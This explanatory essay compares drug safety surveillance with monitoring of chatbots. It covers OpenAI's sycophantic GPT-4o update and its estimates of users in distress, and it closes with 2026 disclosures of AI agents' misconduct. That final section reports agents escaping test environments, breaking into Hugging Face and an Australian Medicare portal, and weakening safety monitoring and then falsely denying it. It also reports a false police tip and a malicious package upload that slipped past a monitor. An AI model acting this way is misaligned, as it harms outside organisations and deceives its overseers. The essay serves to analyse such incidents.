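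Neither figure means that semaglutide users are 2.7 times as likely to harm themselves. The PRR "does not estimate relative risk", according to *The reporting odds ratio and its advantages over the proportional reporting ratio*. Suppose two drugs each have a million users and 100 reports of liver injury. The first has 900 other reports, while the second, which often causes nausea, has 9,900. Liver injury makes up 10% of the first drug's reports and 1% of the second's, so the PRR is 10, even though users report liver injury equally often with both drugs.

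The ratio does have the advantage that some unknowns cancel out. If twice as many people take a drug and nothing else changes, a and b both double and the PRR stays the same. Under-reporting also cancels if it affects all of a drug's side effects equally. Publicity about one side effect breaks that condition, as this invented example shows. The side effect of interest makes up 2% of reports for the comparison drugs throughout:

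| | Reports of the side effect | All reports for the drug | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A, before publicity | 20 | 1,000 | 1.0 |
| Drug A, after a story about this side effect | 60 | 1,040 | 2.9 |
| Drug B, before publicity | 40 | 1,000 | 2.0 |
| Drug B, after a story about a different side effect | 40 | 2,000 | 1.0 |

Drug A gains a signal although it is no more dangerous than before, and Drug B loses one because a thousand unrelated reports dilute the 40 relevant ones.

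The New Zealand figures show the first of these effects. Suicidal thoughts accounted for about 2 of 30 reports on the generic before the television coverage (about 7%) and roughly 96 of 317 during it (30%). Two reports are a very small baseline, but the change would have multiplied any PRR calculated from these reports by about four and a half.

### Testing a signal in health records

Because a signal can arise in many ways, regulators treat it as a reason to look at better data. FDA's Sentinel system uses insurance claims from a network of data partners. Claims show who received a drug, when, and what they were later treated for, so researchers can count the people exposed as well as the events. They can also choose a comparison group, usually people who started another drug for the same disease, and adjust for differences between the groups.

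In July 2023, after receiving reports of suicidal thoughts and self-harm among people taking GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes semaglutide, FDA began an investigation that used Sentinel. The signal looked strong in several databases. *Psychiatric Safety Signals of GLP-1 Receptor Agonists* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a reporting odds ratio of 2.95 for suicidal thoughts in FAERS, compared with other drugs for diabetes and obesity. But the two groups of reports were quite different. Consumers had submitted 85% of the GLP-1 reports and 49% of the comparison reports, and more than half of the comparison reports concerned people aged 65 or over.

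Publicity probably contributed too. Moon and colleagues found that the psychiatric share of GLP-1 reports increased from the quarter in which the European regulator opened a review, while the share for the other drugs stayed flat. But in their trend analysis, the GLP-1 share rose by about 20% a quarter until late 2023 and then levelled off, so part of the rise seems to have come before the review. The signal was also stronger in reports from health professionals alone, which makes worried patients a less convincing explanation, though doctors follow the same news.

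The result depended heavily on the choice of comparison. *Disproportionality Analysis From World Health Organization Data on Semaglutide, Liraglutide, and Suicidality* (Schoretsanitis and colleagues, 2024) reported a ratio for semaglutide and suicidal thoughts of 5.56 compared with the diabetes drug dapagliflozin, and 3.86 compared with metformin. Compared with all medicines, the ratio was 4.45 among people who also took antidepressants and only 1.28 among those who didn't. People already being treated for depression are more likely to have suicidal thoughts whatever else they take.

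The Sentinel Initiative's *Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonists & Intentional Self-Harm* compared 1.16 million people with type 2 diabetes who had started a GLP-1 drug with 1.08 million who had started an SGLT2 inhibitor, another type of diabetes drug. After adjustment, the rate of intentional self-harm was 1.13 cases per 1,000 person-years with GLP-1 drugs and 1.22 with SGLT2 inhibitors. The hazard ratio, which compares the risk in the two groups over time, was 0.93, with a 95% interval of 0.81 to 1.08. A second comparison, with a different class of diabetes drug, gave a hazard ratio of 0.94.

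At these rates, if a million such patients took a GLP-1 drug for a year, about 1,130 would harm themselves even if the drug had no effect, so some reports were bound to arrive. Moon and colleagues found 986 reports of suicidal thoughts, which are more common than self-harm, filed over more than four years.

The study was limited because its main comparisons covered people with diabetes, while the warnings about suicidal thoughts were on versions sold for weight loss, and because claims include only self-harm that was treated and recorded. FDA therefore also pooled 91 placebo-controlled trials with 107,910 patients and found no increase in suicidal thoughts or behavior. In January 2026, FDA (2026) asked the makers of Saxenda, Wegovy and Zepbound to remove the warnings, which dated from the drugs' approval and drew on experience with older weight-loss medicines.

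Later research did confirm a signal about the rotavirus vaccine RotaShield. It went on sale in the US in 1998, and by July 1999 the national database for vaccine reports had received 15 reports of intussusception, in which an infant's bowel folds into itself. Most cases had begun within a week of a dose. That month, before controlled studies were complete, health officials advised doctors to stop using the vaccine, and the maker withdrew it in October. Kramarz and colleagues (2001) later examined the records of about 463,000 children in managed-care organisations, 56,000 of whom had received the vaccine. They found 340 cases per 100,000 person-years three to seven days after a dose, compared with 25 in unvaccinated children. This was about one extra case for every 11,000 children vaccinated.

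Fifteen reports of intussusception after the vaccine were more informative than hundreds of reports of suicidal thoughts in people taking GLP-1 drugs, because intussusception is rare and unmistakable and followed the vaccine within days. Suicidal thoughts are common, have many causes and can begin at any point in months of treatment.

### What carries over to AI systems

Under-reporting and publicity distort complaints about chatbots in the same way. Many of the harms people worry about most, including self-harm, also happen to people who have never used a chatbot. A regulator could still calculate a PRR by comparing the share of complaints about one model that involve self-harm with the share for other models, and treat a high value as a reason to investigate.

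Complaints about AI would be harder to match to a specific product than reports about drugs. A manufacturer's report on a drug includes the dose, the dates of treatment, the lot number and a product code. A developer can change the model behind a chatbot without telling anyone, so two people who complain about the same chatbot in the same week may have used different models. Developers could fix this by attaching the exact model version to every complaint.

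A developer that has kept the old model can replay a reported conversation a thousand times and count how often the harmful reply comes back. Repeated testing like this is rarely possible with a drug. The reporting rule for medicines calls for information on whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug and returned when they resumed it. That pattern is strong evidence that the drug caused the reaction, but testing for it can be dangerous. Replaying the conversation would show how the model responds to it, but not how many users have one like it or whether the reply hurt anybody.

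Drug regulators also have a common vocabulary. FDA codes side effects with a standard dictionary called MedDRA, so Scavone and colleagues could find reports of suicide and self-injury by searching for 14 of its terms. The coding is imperfect, and the New Zealand researchers had to look for patients' "brain zaps" under electric shock sensations. AI developers have no equivalent dictionary in general use. If one company files distressing conversations under self-harm and another files similar ones under emotional dependence, the first will have the higher PRR for self-harm even if their models behave identically.

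The confirmation step is the hardest to reproduce for chatbots. An insurer's records show both that a person took a drug and that they later needed treatment. With a chatbot, the developer has the records of use, while hospitals and insurers have the records of harm. The developer knows how much people use its product more precisely than any drug company does, down to the individual message, but outsiders can't check this data, even where the law requires the developer to report serious incidents. A study like Sentinel's would have to link users' accounts to their health records, which would require the users' consent or new legal powers.

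It would also need a fair comparison group. People who turn to a chatbot when they are distressed may already be at higher risk, and there is no obvious group to compare them with, as there is when patients starting one diabetes drug are compared with patients starting another. A developer could create one by choosing at random who gets a new model first, as Tesla could with its free trials.

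## ChatGPT: user complaints and company percentages

OpenAI has twice published unusual detail about how ChatGPT behaves in use. In spring 2025 it explained how an update had made the chatbot flatter people, which users' complaints had helped expose. That October it estimated how many users show signs of a mental health crisis in their chats. Complaints worked well in the first case, but for reasons that don't apply to most of the harms in the second.

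### The April 2025 update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. A user on OpenAI's forum complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that it called people "brilliant, visionary, sometimes even divine". Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

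OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before release:

| Check | What OpenAI looked at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Scores on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the update |
| Expert testers | Impressions of staff who spent a long time with the model | Some thought its behavior felt slightly off |

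None of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The expert testers did not name it either, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. OpenAI launched the update because users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and A/B results over the testers' impressions.

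That criticism is easier to make in hindsight. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about most updates, their unease about this one was weak evidence of a problem.

### Why thumbs-up ratings can favor flattery

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

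An invented example shows how a change in weighting can do this. Somebody asks for an opinion on a poor business plan, and the model could give a candid answer or a flattering one:

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Users' ratings | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Total if ratings count for 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

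Training favors candor with the first weighting and flattery with the second, although both signals score the answers exactly as before.

Users also rate an answer when they read it, before they know whether the advice was good. Someone whose business fails a year later is unlikely to go back and change the rating. OpenAI wrote in its first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

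The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings used in training. OpenAI had trained the model to get these ratings and then counted how often it got them. A good result showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were better. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely without fixing this problem.

### What the complaints exposed

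OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback for two days after the rollout, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, the company changed the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, whereas Tesla took seven months to report a fatal FSD crash to NHTSA.

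Speed mattered because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Complaints could lead to a withdrawal this quickly because the fault was common and easy to see. Anyone who doubted a complaint could check it by typing in a silly idea and reading the reply. OpenAI could decide to withdraw the update without knowing how many conversations had gone wrong, and it gives no number in either of its accounts.

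But the people who complained had noticed the flattery and disliked it. A user who believed the chatbot's claim that he was divine had no reason to complain. Complaints are therefore a good way to detect sycophancy in general, but they tend to miss the users it harms most.

OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch even without a precise measurement, to test for sycophancy before each release, and to sometimes offer updates to volunteers first. It also promised to announce small updates and explain their known limitations.

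The rollback restored an older GPT-4o, which had a milder form of the same fault. In August 2026, Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI models, published tests with simulated users in a mental health crisis. GPT-4o and two rival models of its generation reinforced delusions or mania in 69–82% of those conversations, compared with roughly 2–36% for the newest models. GPT-4o is no longer available in ChatGPT, so Transluce tested it through the developer interface. The model may have behaved somewhat differently in ChatGPT.

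### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published on 27 October, the company estimated how many users show three kinds of distress. The numbers of people below assume 800 million weekly users, the total that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that month:

| Sign in a user's chats | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
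|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The rows overlap because some users show more than one sign. The two percentages for suicide also use different definitions, since the share of messages includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. More than a billion people used ChatGPT each week by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 2025 percentages had not changed by then, 700,000 people would have shown signs of psychosis or mania and 1.5 million would have shown signs of suicidal planning.

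OpenAI wrote detailed definitions of each kind of distress, asked outside clinicians to review them, and used an automated system to flag matching conversations. It described the results as initial estimates that "may change materially", partly because small differences in method have a large effect on measurements of rare events. It also warned that later measurements might not be comparable, so if it reported 0.10% next year instead of 0.15%, readers could not tell whether a smaller share of users were suicidal or the company had changed its definitions.

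Others have repeated the estimate without the caveats. For example, Bentley and colleagues (2026) write in JMIR AI that roughly 1.2 million weekly users "indicate a suicide plan or intent", although OpenAI had written of "potential" planning or intent.

A weekly figure also doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The annual total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed these signs every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. The true number must lie between the two, and OpenAI could calculate it from its records.

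### False alarms when distress is rare

A classifier that is right nearly all the time can still be wrong about half the people it flags. Suppose 0.1% of users are truly suicidal. The classifier flags 90% of them, which is its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else, which is its false-positive rate. Its specificity, the share of other users it correctly leaves alone, is 99.9%. Among a million users, the results would be:

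| | Suicidal | Not suicidal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 900 | 999 | 1,899 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 998,001 | 998,101 |

About 53% of the flagged users are false alarms. Using the flagged share as the estimate would give 0.19%, nearly twice the true figure.

If the error rates are known, the mistake can be corrected. Let p be the true share and q the flagged share. The flagged users are the suicidal ones whom the classifier catches and the others whom it flags by mistake, so

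q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for p gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the example, that is (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or 0.1%.

OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that its system has to accept some false positives in order to catch enough real cases, but it gives no error rates. It also doesn't say whether it corrected its estimates for them. If 0.15% is simply the share of users its system flagged, the true share could be quite different:

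| Assumed sensitivity | Assumed false-positive rate | True share | People among 800 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.16% | 1.2 million |
| 90% | 0.05% | 0.11% | 890,000 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.06% | 440,000 |
| 50% | 0.01% | 0.28% | 2.2 million |

With a false-positive rate of 0.15%, the true share could even be zero.

False alarms also accumulate over a week. If a classifier is run on each message and wrongly flags one in 100,000, someone who sends 100 messages in a week has about a 0.1% chance of being wrongly flagged. Heavy users would then appear more distressed than light users because they send more messages.

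OpenAI could measure part of the error fairly easily by asking clinicians to read a few hundred flagged conversations and count the false alarms. Finding the cases that the system missed is much harder. In the example above, a clinician would have to read the chats of about 10,000 unflagged users to find one. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of human reviewers who already cannot keep up with the disturbing material.

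### An independent estimate from public chats

McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, applied their own classifier to 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The classifier flagged 1,317 conversations (0.21%) under a narrow definition, in which a real person explicitly seeks help with a psychological problem. Under a broad definition that included any mention of mental health, it flagged 30,394 (4.90%), about 23 times as many.

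Company figures are hard to compare because companies categorize conversations differently. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis in which 1.9% of ChatGPT conversations concerned relationships and personal reflection, and one by Anthropic in which roughly 6% of conversations with its chatbot Claude involved personal guidance. The higher percentage doesn't show that Claude's users confide more.

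Unlike OpenAI, McBain and colleagues published their classifier's error rates. Two people read 370 conversations, with a third to settle disagreements, and found that the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%. But these rates can't be used to correct the published percentages. A classifier that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated conversations should flag at least about 5% of any collection, and this one flagged only 4.90% with the broad definition and 0.21% with the narrow one. Correcting the broad figure gives (0.049 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.87 + 0.95 − 1), or about −0.1%, which is impossible.

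The error rates also imply that the classifier flagged roughly 50 of the 370 conversations, but a flagged share of 4.90% would be about 18. Either the 370 conversations were not typical of the whole collection, or the readers and the classifier used a broader definition than either published one. McBain and colleagues report that 67% of the conversations flagged in the check were real cases. Correcting the broad definition's percentage with that figure and the sensitivity would give a true share of 3.8%. Published error rates are useful for correcting a percentage only if they were measured with the same definition and on the same kind of conversations.

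People who knew that others might read their chats may also have confided less, so the collection probably contains fewer crises than ordinary ChatGPT traffic. Outsiders have had limited access to that traffic. OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised data on how people discuss mental health with their chatbots. Transluce used the data to make its simulated users more realistic and published a privacy-preserving version for others to study.

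### How well ChatGPT answers

The share of users in distress doesn't measure the chatbot's faults, though people often treat it as if it did. If 0.15% of users mention suicide, that mainly shows that ChatGPT has a great many users and that some people are suicidal. Someone has to read ChatGPT's answers to judge how well it responded.

OpenAI reported three kinds of evidence that a new version of GPT-5 had improved. The table gives the reduction in answers that fell short of the behavior OpenAI wanted:

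| Topic | Real conversations, against August's GPT-5 | Automated test, against the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 65% | 89% (from 73% of answers to 8%) | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% (from 23% to 9%) | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 94% (from 50% to 3%) | 42% |

The figures for real conversations matter most, but OpenAI gave no starting rate for them. A 65% reduction could mean that the share of bad answers fell from 10% to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million users had received one answer that mattered, 42,000 of those answers would still be bad in the first case and 4,200 in the second.

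For psychosis and emotional reliance, the automated tests show much larger improvements than the clinicians found. The two comparisons use different older models and different conversations, so their results need not match. But OpenAI used the same written definitions of good and bad behavior to train the model and to grade it. As with the thumbs-up ratings, a model can learn to satisfy the measure faster than it learns to help people. The clinicians' ratings are a partial check on this, though the clinicians agreed on only 71–77% of answers, so a difference of a few points between two models could depend on who did the rating.

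Readers have also mistaken the test scores for failure rates in ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reported that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines "9% of the time". The 9% comes from a test of more than 1,000 conversations that OpenAI chose as likely to produce bad answers, and it counts every kind of failure, not only missing referrals. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says that such error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".

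Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, used the same test results to estimate harm across the US. They assumed that 0.15% of weekly users of every chatbot discuss suicide or self-harm, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's tests, they assumed that chatbots answered badly 60% of the time until July 2025, then 20% until October, and 8% from then on. They concluded that bad conversations increased from 2.4 million to 4 million, while their share of the total fell by almost half.

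Mengesha and colleagues are right to separate the amount of use from the rate of failure, and they state their assumptions openly. But their totals are probably far too high, because they apply error rates from difficult test cases to ordinary conversations. The downward trend is more believable. It would hold if ordinary failures fell in the same proportion as failures on the tests, though nobody outside the companies can check whether they did. The researchers themselves give only a 59% probability that use increased while harm per conversation fell.

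Independent tests support the claim that newer models answer better. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models from several companies and found almost no cases in which recent models endorsed or facilitated suicide. The models still had trouble with less obvious cases, such as creative writing that seems to be about the user's own death. A product's safety also depends on more than the model's answers. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report on a failure in the system meant to notify parents, which testing those answers would not reveal.

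### Whether ChatGPT causes harm

The number of distressed users and the quality of ChatGPT's answers don't show whether using it worsens people's mental health. In August 2026, a review of 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots found that it is still unclear how often sycophancy, bias and invented facts occur and how they affect users (SmarterArticles' *The Unproven Cure* (2026)).

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't would be misleading. A US survey of adolescents and young adults, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, found that 19.2% had used a chatbot for mental health advice. The share was 27.7% among the 21.1% of the sample who had recently discussed their mental health with a doctor. These figures imply that about 30% of the chatbot users had recently seen a doctor about their mental health, compared with 19% of everyone else.

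If people who had seen a doctor were five times as likely to harm themselves as those who hadn't, and chatbots had no effect, chatbot users would still have a 26% higher rate of self-harm. Researchers could adjust for doctor's visits, but many distressed people never see a doctor and may use a chatbot for that reason.

A fair comparison group would be people who were equally distressed at the start and had similar histories and access to care, but did not use the chatbot. It would need to include people a chatbot might have helped as well as people it might have hurt. In the survey, 91.7% of people who had asked a chatbot for advice found it at least somewhat helpful. This is weak evidence of benefit, because people also rated the April update well.

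OpenAI could more easily compare two versions of ChatGPT by giving the new one to randomly chosen users and tracking signs of distress in both groups, not only ratings. The test would have to be large, because signs of psychosis or mania appear among only 0.07% of weekly users. Two groups of 100,000 would have about 70 cases each. If the new model increased the number by 20%, its group would have 84, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 5 million people in each group, the counts would be 4,200 and 3,500, and chance could not explain the difference. Even then, OpenAI would have measured only what people typed, not whether more of them harmed themselves or went to hospital.

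### What lawsuits and individual cases establish

In August 2025 the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. Two legal groups filed seven more suits that November, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed the company about user safety (Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026)).

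The chat log is the strongest evidence in such cases. A complete log records what the model wrote, what the user had told it beforehand, and whether the model suggested getting help. It can therefore prove what the product did, just as a urinary stone made of a drug can prove that the drug formed the stone. It can't prove that a reply caused a death, since a suicidal person usually has other reasons for despair. Lawyers also choose which passages to quote, and a few bad replies can look different when read among thousands of others.

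Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied whole chat logs instead of excerpts. They collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them psychologically, or whose families said so. An AI model labelled the messages, and two researchers checked every message it marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages labelled suicidal and 82 of the 133 labelled violent. Even in a group chosen for serious problems, 15% of the suicidal labels and 38% of the violent labels were false alarms.

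After users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%. One man wanted to kill employees of an AI company because he believed they had killed his "AI girlfriend". The chatbot suggested that he first try to bring her back and then seek retribution. Logs like this show that safeguards can fail badly when a user is losing touch with reality.

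The chat logs don't establish what made the users delusional. Moore and colleagues excluded logs without evidence of delusions, so their sample can't show whether chatbots flatter people without delusions less often. They found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romantic messages may have kept people talking, or people already attached to the chatbot may have talked longer and expressed more affection. Logs from equally heavy users without delusions would help separate these explanations.

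The confirmed suicidal messages make up about 0.02% of all messages in the logs, or about 0.04% if half the messages came from users. Both figures are below the 0.05% OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT as a whole, although these 19 people were in far more trouble than the average user. This is probably because Moore and colleagues set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms, while OpenAI counted implicit signs and accepted more errors. Percentages from two different classifiers therefore can't be assumed to measure the same thing.

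Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, used a mathematical model to argue that a flattering chatbot could lead even a perfectly rational user into false beliefs. *DelusionEval* (2026) had current chatbots continue 677 conversation histories from 18 people who had reported delusional spirals, and the chatbots still showed many of the same behaviors. Individual cases are useful for this kind of test because a developer can repeat it on each new model without knowing how common the cases are.

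The number of known cases is almost useless for estimating how common such cases are. The Human Line Project, a support group, has documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. Dividing that by 800 million weekly users gives one in 2.7 million, which would be reassuring only if the group heard about nearly every case. Moore and colleagues cite a study of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, but psychiatrists see only people who seek treatment and may not ask about chatbots.

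Many cases will leave no trace outside the chat. In the survey of young people, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide, had confided her suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend, according to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Her case shows that a chat can contain the only warning of a death, but not whether she would have told a person if the chatbot had not existed.

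Some deaths would also follow ChatGPT use by coincidence. If its 800 million weekly users died by suicide at a rate of 10 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the worldwide rate, about 1,500 would die each week even without any effect from the chatbot. Many of them would have used it in their last days, and some would have discussed their feelings with it. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore compatible with ChatGPT slightly increasing suicides, having no effect on them, or preventing more than it causes.

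Databases of AI incidents can't fill this gap, because they collect mostly what the press reports. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in the US. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to at least 10,014. Two entries account for nearly all of that increase, and one of them was OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A company that looks for distressed users and publishes the result therefore appears far more harmful in this count than a company that doesn't look for them.

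## Company disclosures of AI agents' misconduct in 2026

Users can complain about a chatbot's answers because they read them. When an AI agent misbehaves on another organisation's computers, often only its developer has a full record of what it did. Most of what the public knows about such cases in 2026 comes from two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic.

In July, OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its Claude models had also gained unauthorized access to real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). Anthropic has since raised its count of these break-ins from three to four.

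OpenAI had published 19 cases of misconduct by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

Outside researchers revealed one episode involving OpenAI's agents before the company did. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by the agents on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the posts.

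Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, and evaded the limits of its web tool. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The table compares the three sets of disclosures. A transcript is the record of what an agent wrote and did during one run. METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

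| | OpenAI's cases | Anthropic's four break-ins | Anthropic's 9 October report |
|---|---|---|---|
| What made an event reportable | OpenAI's judgement | Unauthorized access to a real outside system | An unintended action in one of four categories |
| How it came to light | A review of past runs (Medicare), outside researchers (the wiki) | Searches of transcripts | Evaluations and internal use |
| A known delay | 83 days before OpenAI told the Australian government | About seven months before Anthropic found the oldest case | About 81 days before Anthropic told Philadelphia police |
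| Whom the company told | Services Australia, and the European Commission about the wiki | All affected parties, and METR | Each government agency involved, and the White House |
| Number of agent runs | "Billions" in one review | 141,000, then 481 million | Examples, not a rate |

### The Medicare portal and the Philadelphia tip

An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website after the company's researchers asked it to look into public spending on medicine, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent got into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that it had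 reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. When the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public on 24 September, he criticized the delay and the use of a general mailbox. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

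The Philadelphia case began in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled in a form on a police website about unsolved murders. Although it had no information, it wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," as quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip was marked as spam, so it probably wasted little police time. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October.

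*Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an editorial on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, gives two lengths for the delay, 81 days and nine. If the 81 days end when Anthropic notified the police, Claude sent the tip on 18 July. The nine days presumably run from Anthropic's discovery of the tip to that notification, which would put the discovery on 28 September. These dates are less certain than the Australian ones.

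| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June | About 18 July |
| Company discovers it | By 12 August (up to 54 days) | About 28 September (72 days) |
| Company tells the organisation affected | 10 September (at least 29 days later) | 7 October (9 days later) |
| Total | 83 days | About 81 days |

The police and the Australians waited almost equally long to be told, but for different reasons. Anthropic seems to have been slower than OpenAI to notice its incident, but quicker to disclose it afterwards. If a deadline ran from discovery, as the deadlines for American crash reports do, Anthropic's nine days would look much better than OpenAI's 29, despite the similar waits. Such a deadline would also give a company no reason to search its logs sooner.

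OpenAI's 29-day delay is harder to excuse. During that time it knew of a vulnerability in a government server that the government was unaware of, and someone else could have found it. OpenAI may have needed time to establish what its agent had accessed, but it could have warned Services Australia about the vulnerability before finishing that work.

Neither organisation had discovered the agent's involvement itself. Services Australia learned of the break-in from OpenAI's email, and the police had little reason to suspect that a piece of spam came from an AI company's model. Researchers can check a robotaxi company's account against police reports, but they had no comparable outside record here. The wiki was an exception because the agents posted on public pages, and the researchers could rebuild deleted pages from the edit history.

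### Why searching harder raises the count

Anthropic's fourth known break-in happened in January 2026, but the company missed it in its first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic says it wanted to disclose incidents quickly and relied on an AI agent for the search, which overlooked a batch of transcripts. Staff found the batch in August while collecting material for METR. Counting this earlier incident raised the number of known incidents by a third.

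Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated screen for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents again, but no others of similar or worse severity.

This is reassuring, but less so than 481 million transcripts might suggest. Anthropic also tested newer monitors that look for sabotage and reckless behavior by reading a model's reasoning afterward. They would have missed the most serious of the four incidents, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and 15 systems installed it. The model had reasoned that it was in a simulation, and the monitor accepted this. The wide search caught the incident, but Anthropic already knew about the incident when designing the search. An unknown incident with equally plausible reasoning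 could have been harder to find.

Routine monitoring also increases the number of incidents a company knows about, even when its agents behave no differently. According to AiNews, OpenAI used its GPT-5.4 model to review tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents. The monitor found every incident that employees had reported and others that they had not. It could flag misconduct within 30 minutes, but OpenAI took weeks to discover the Medicare breach, which suggests that the monitor did not cover that agent or did not detect the problem.

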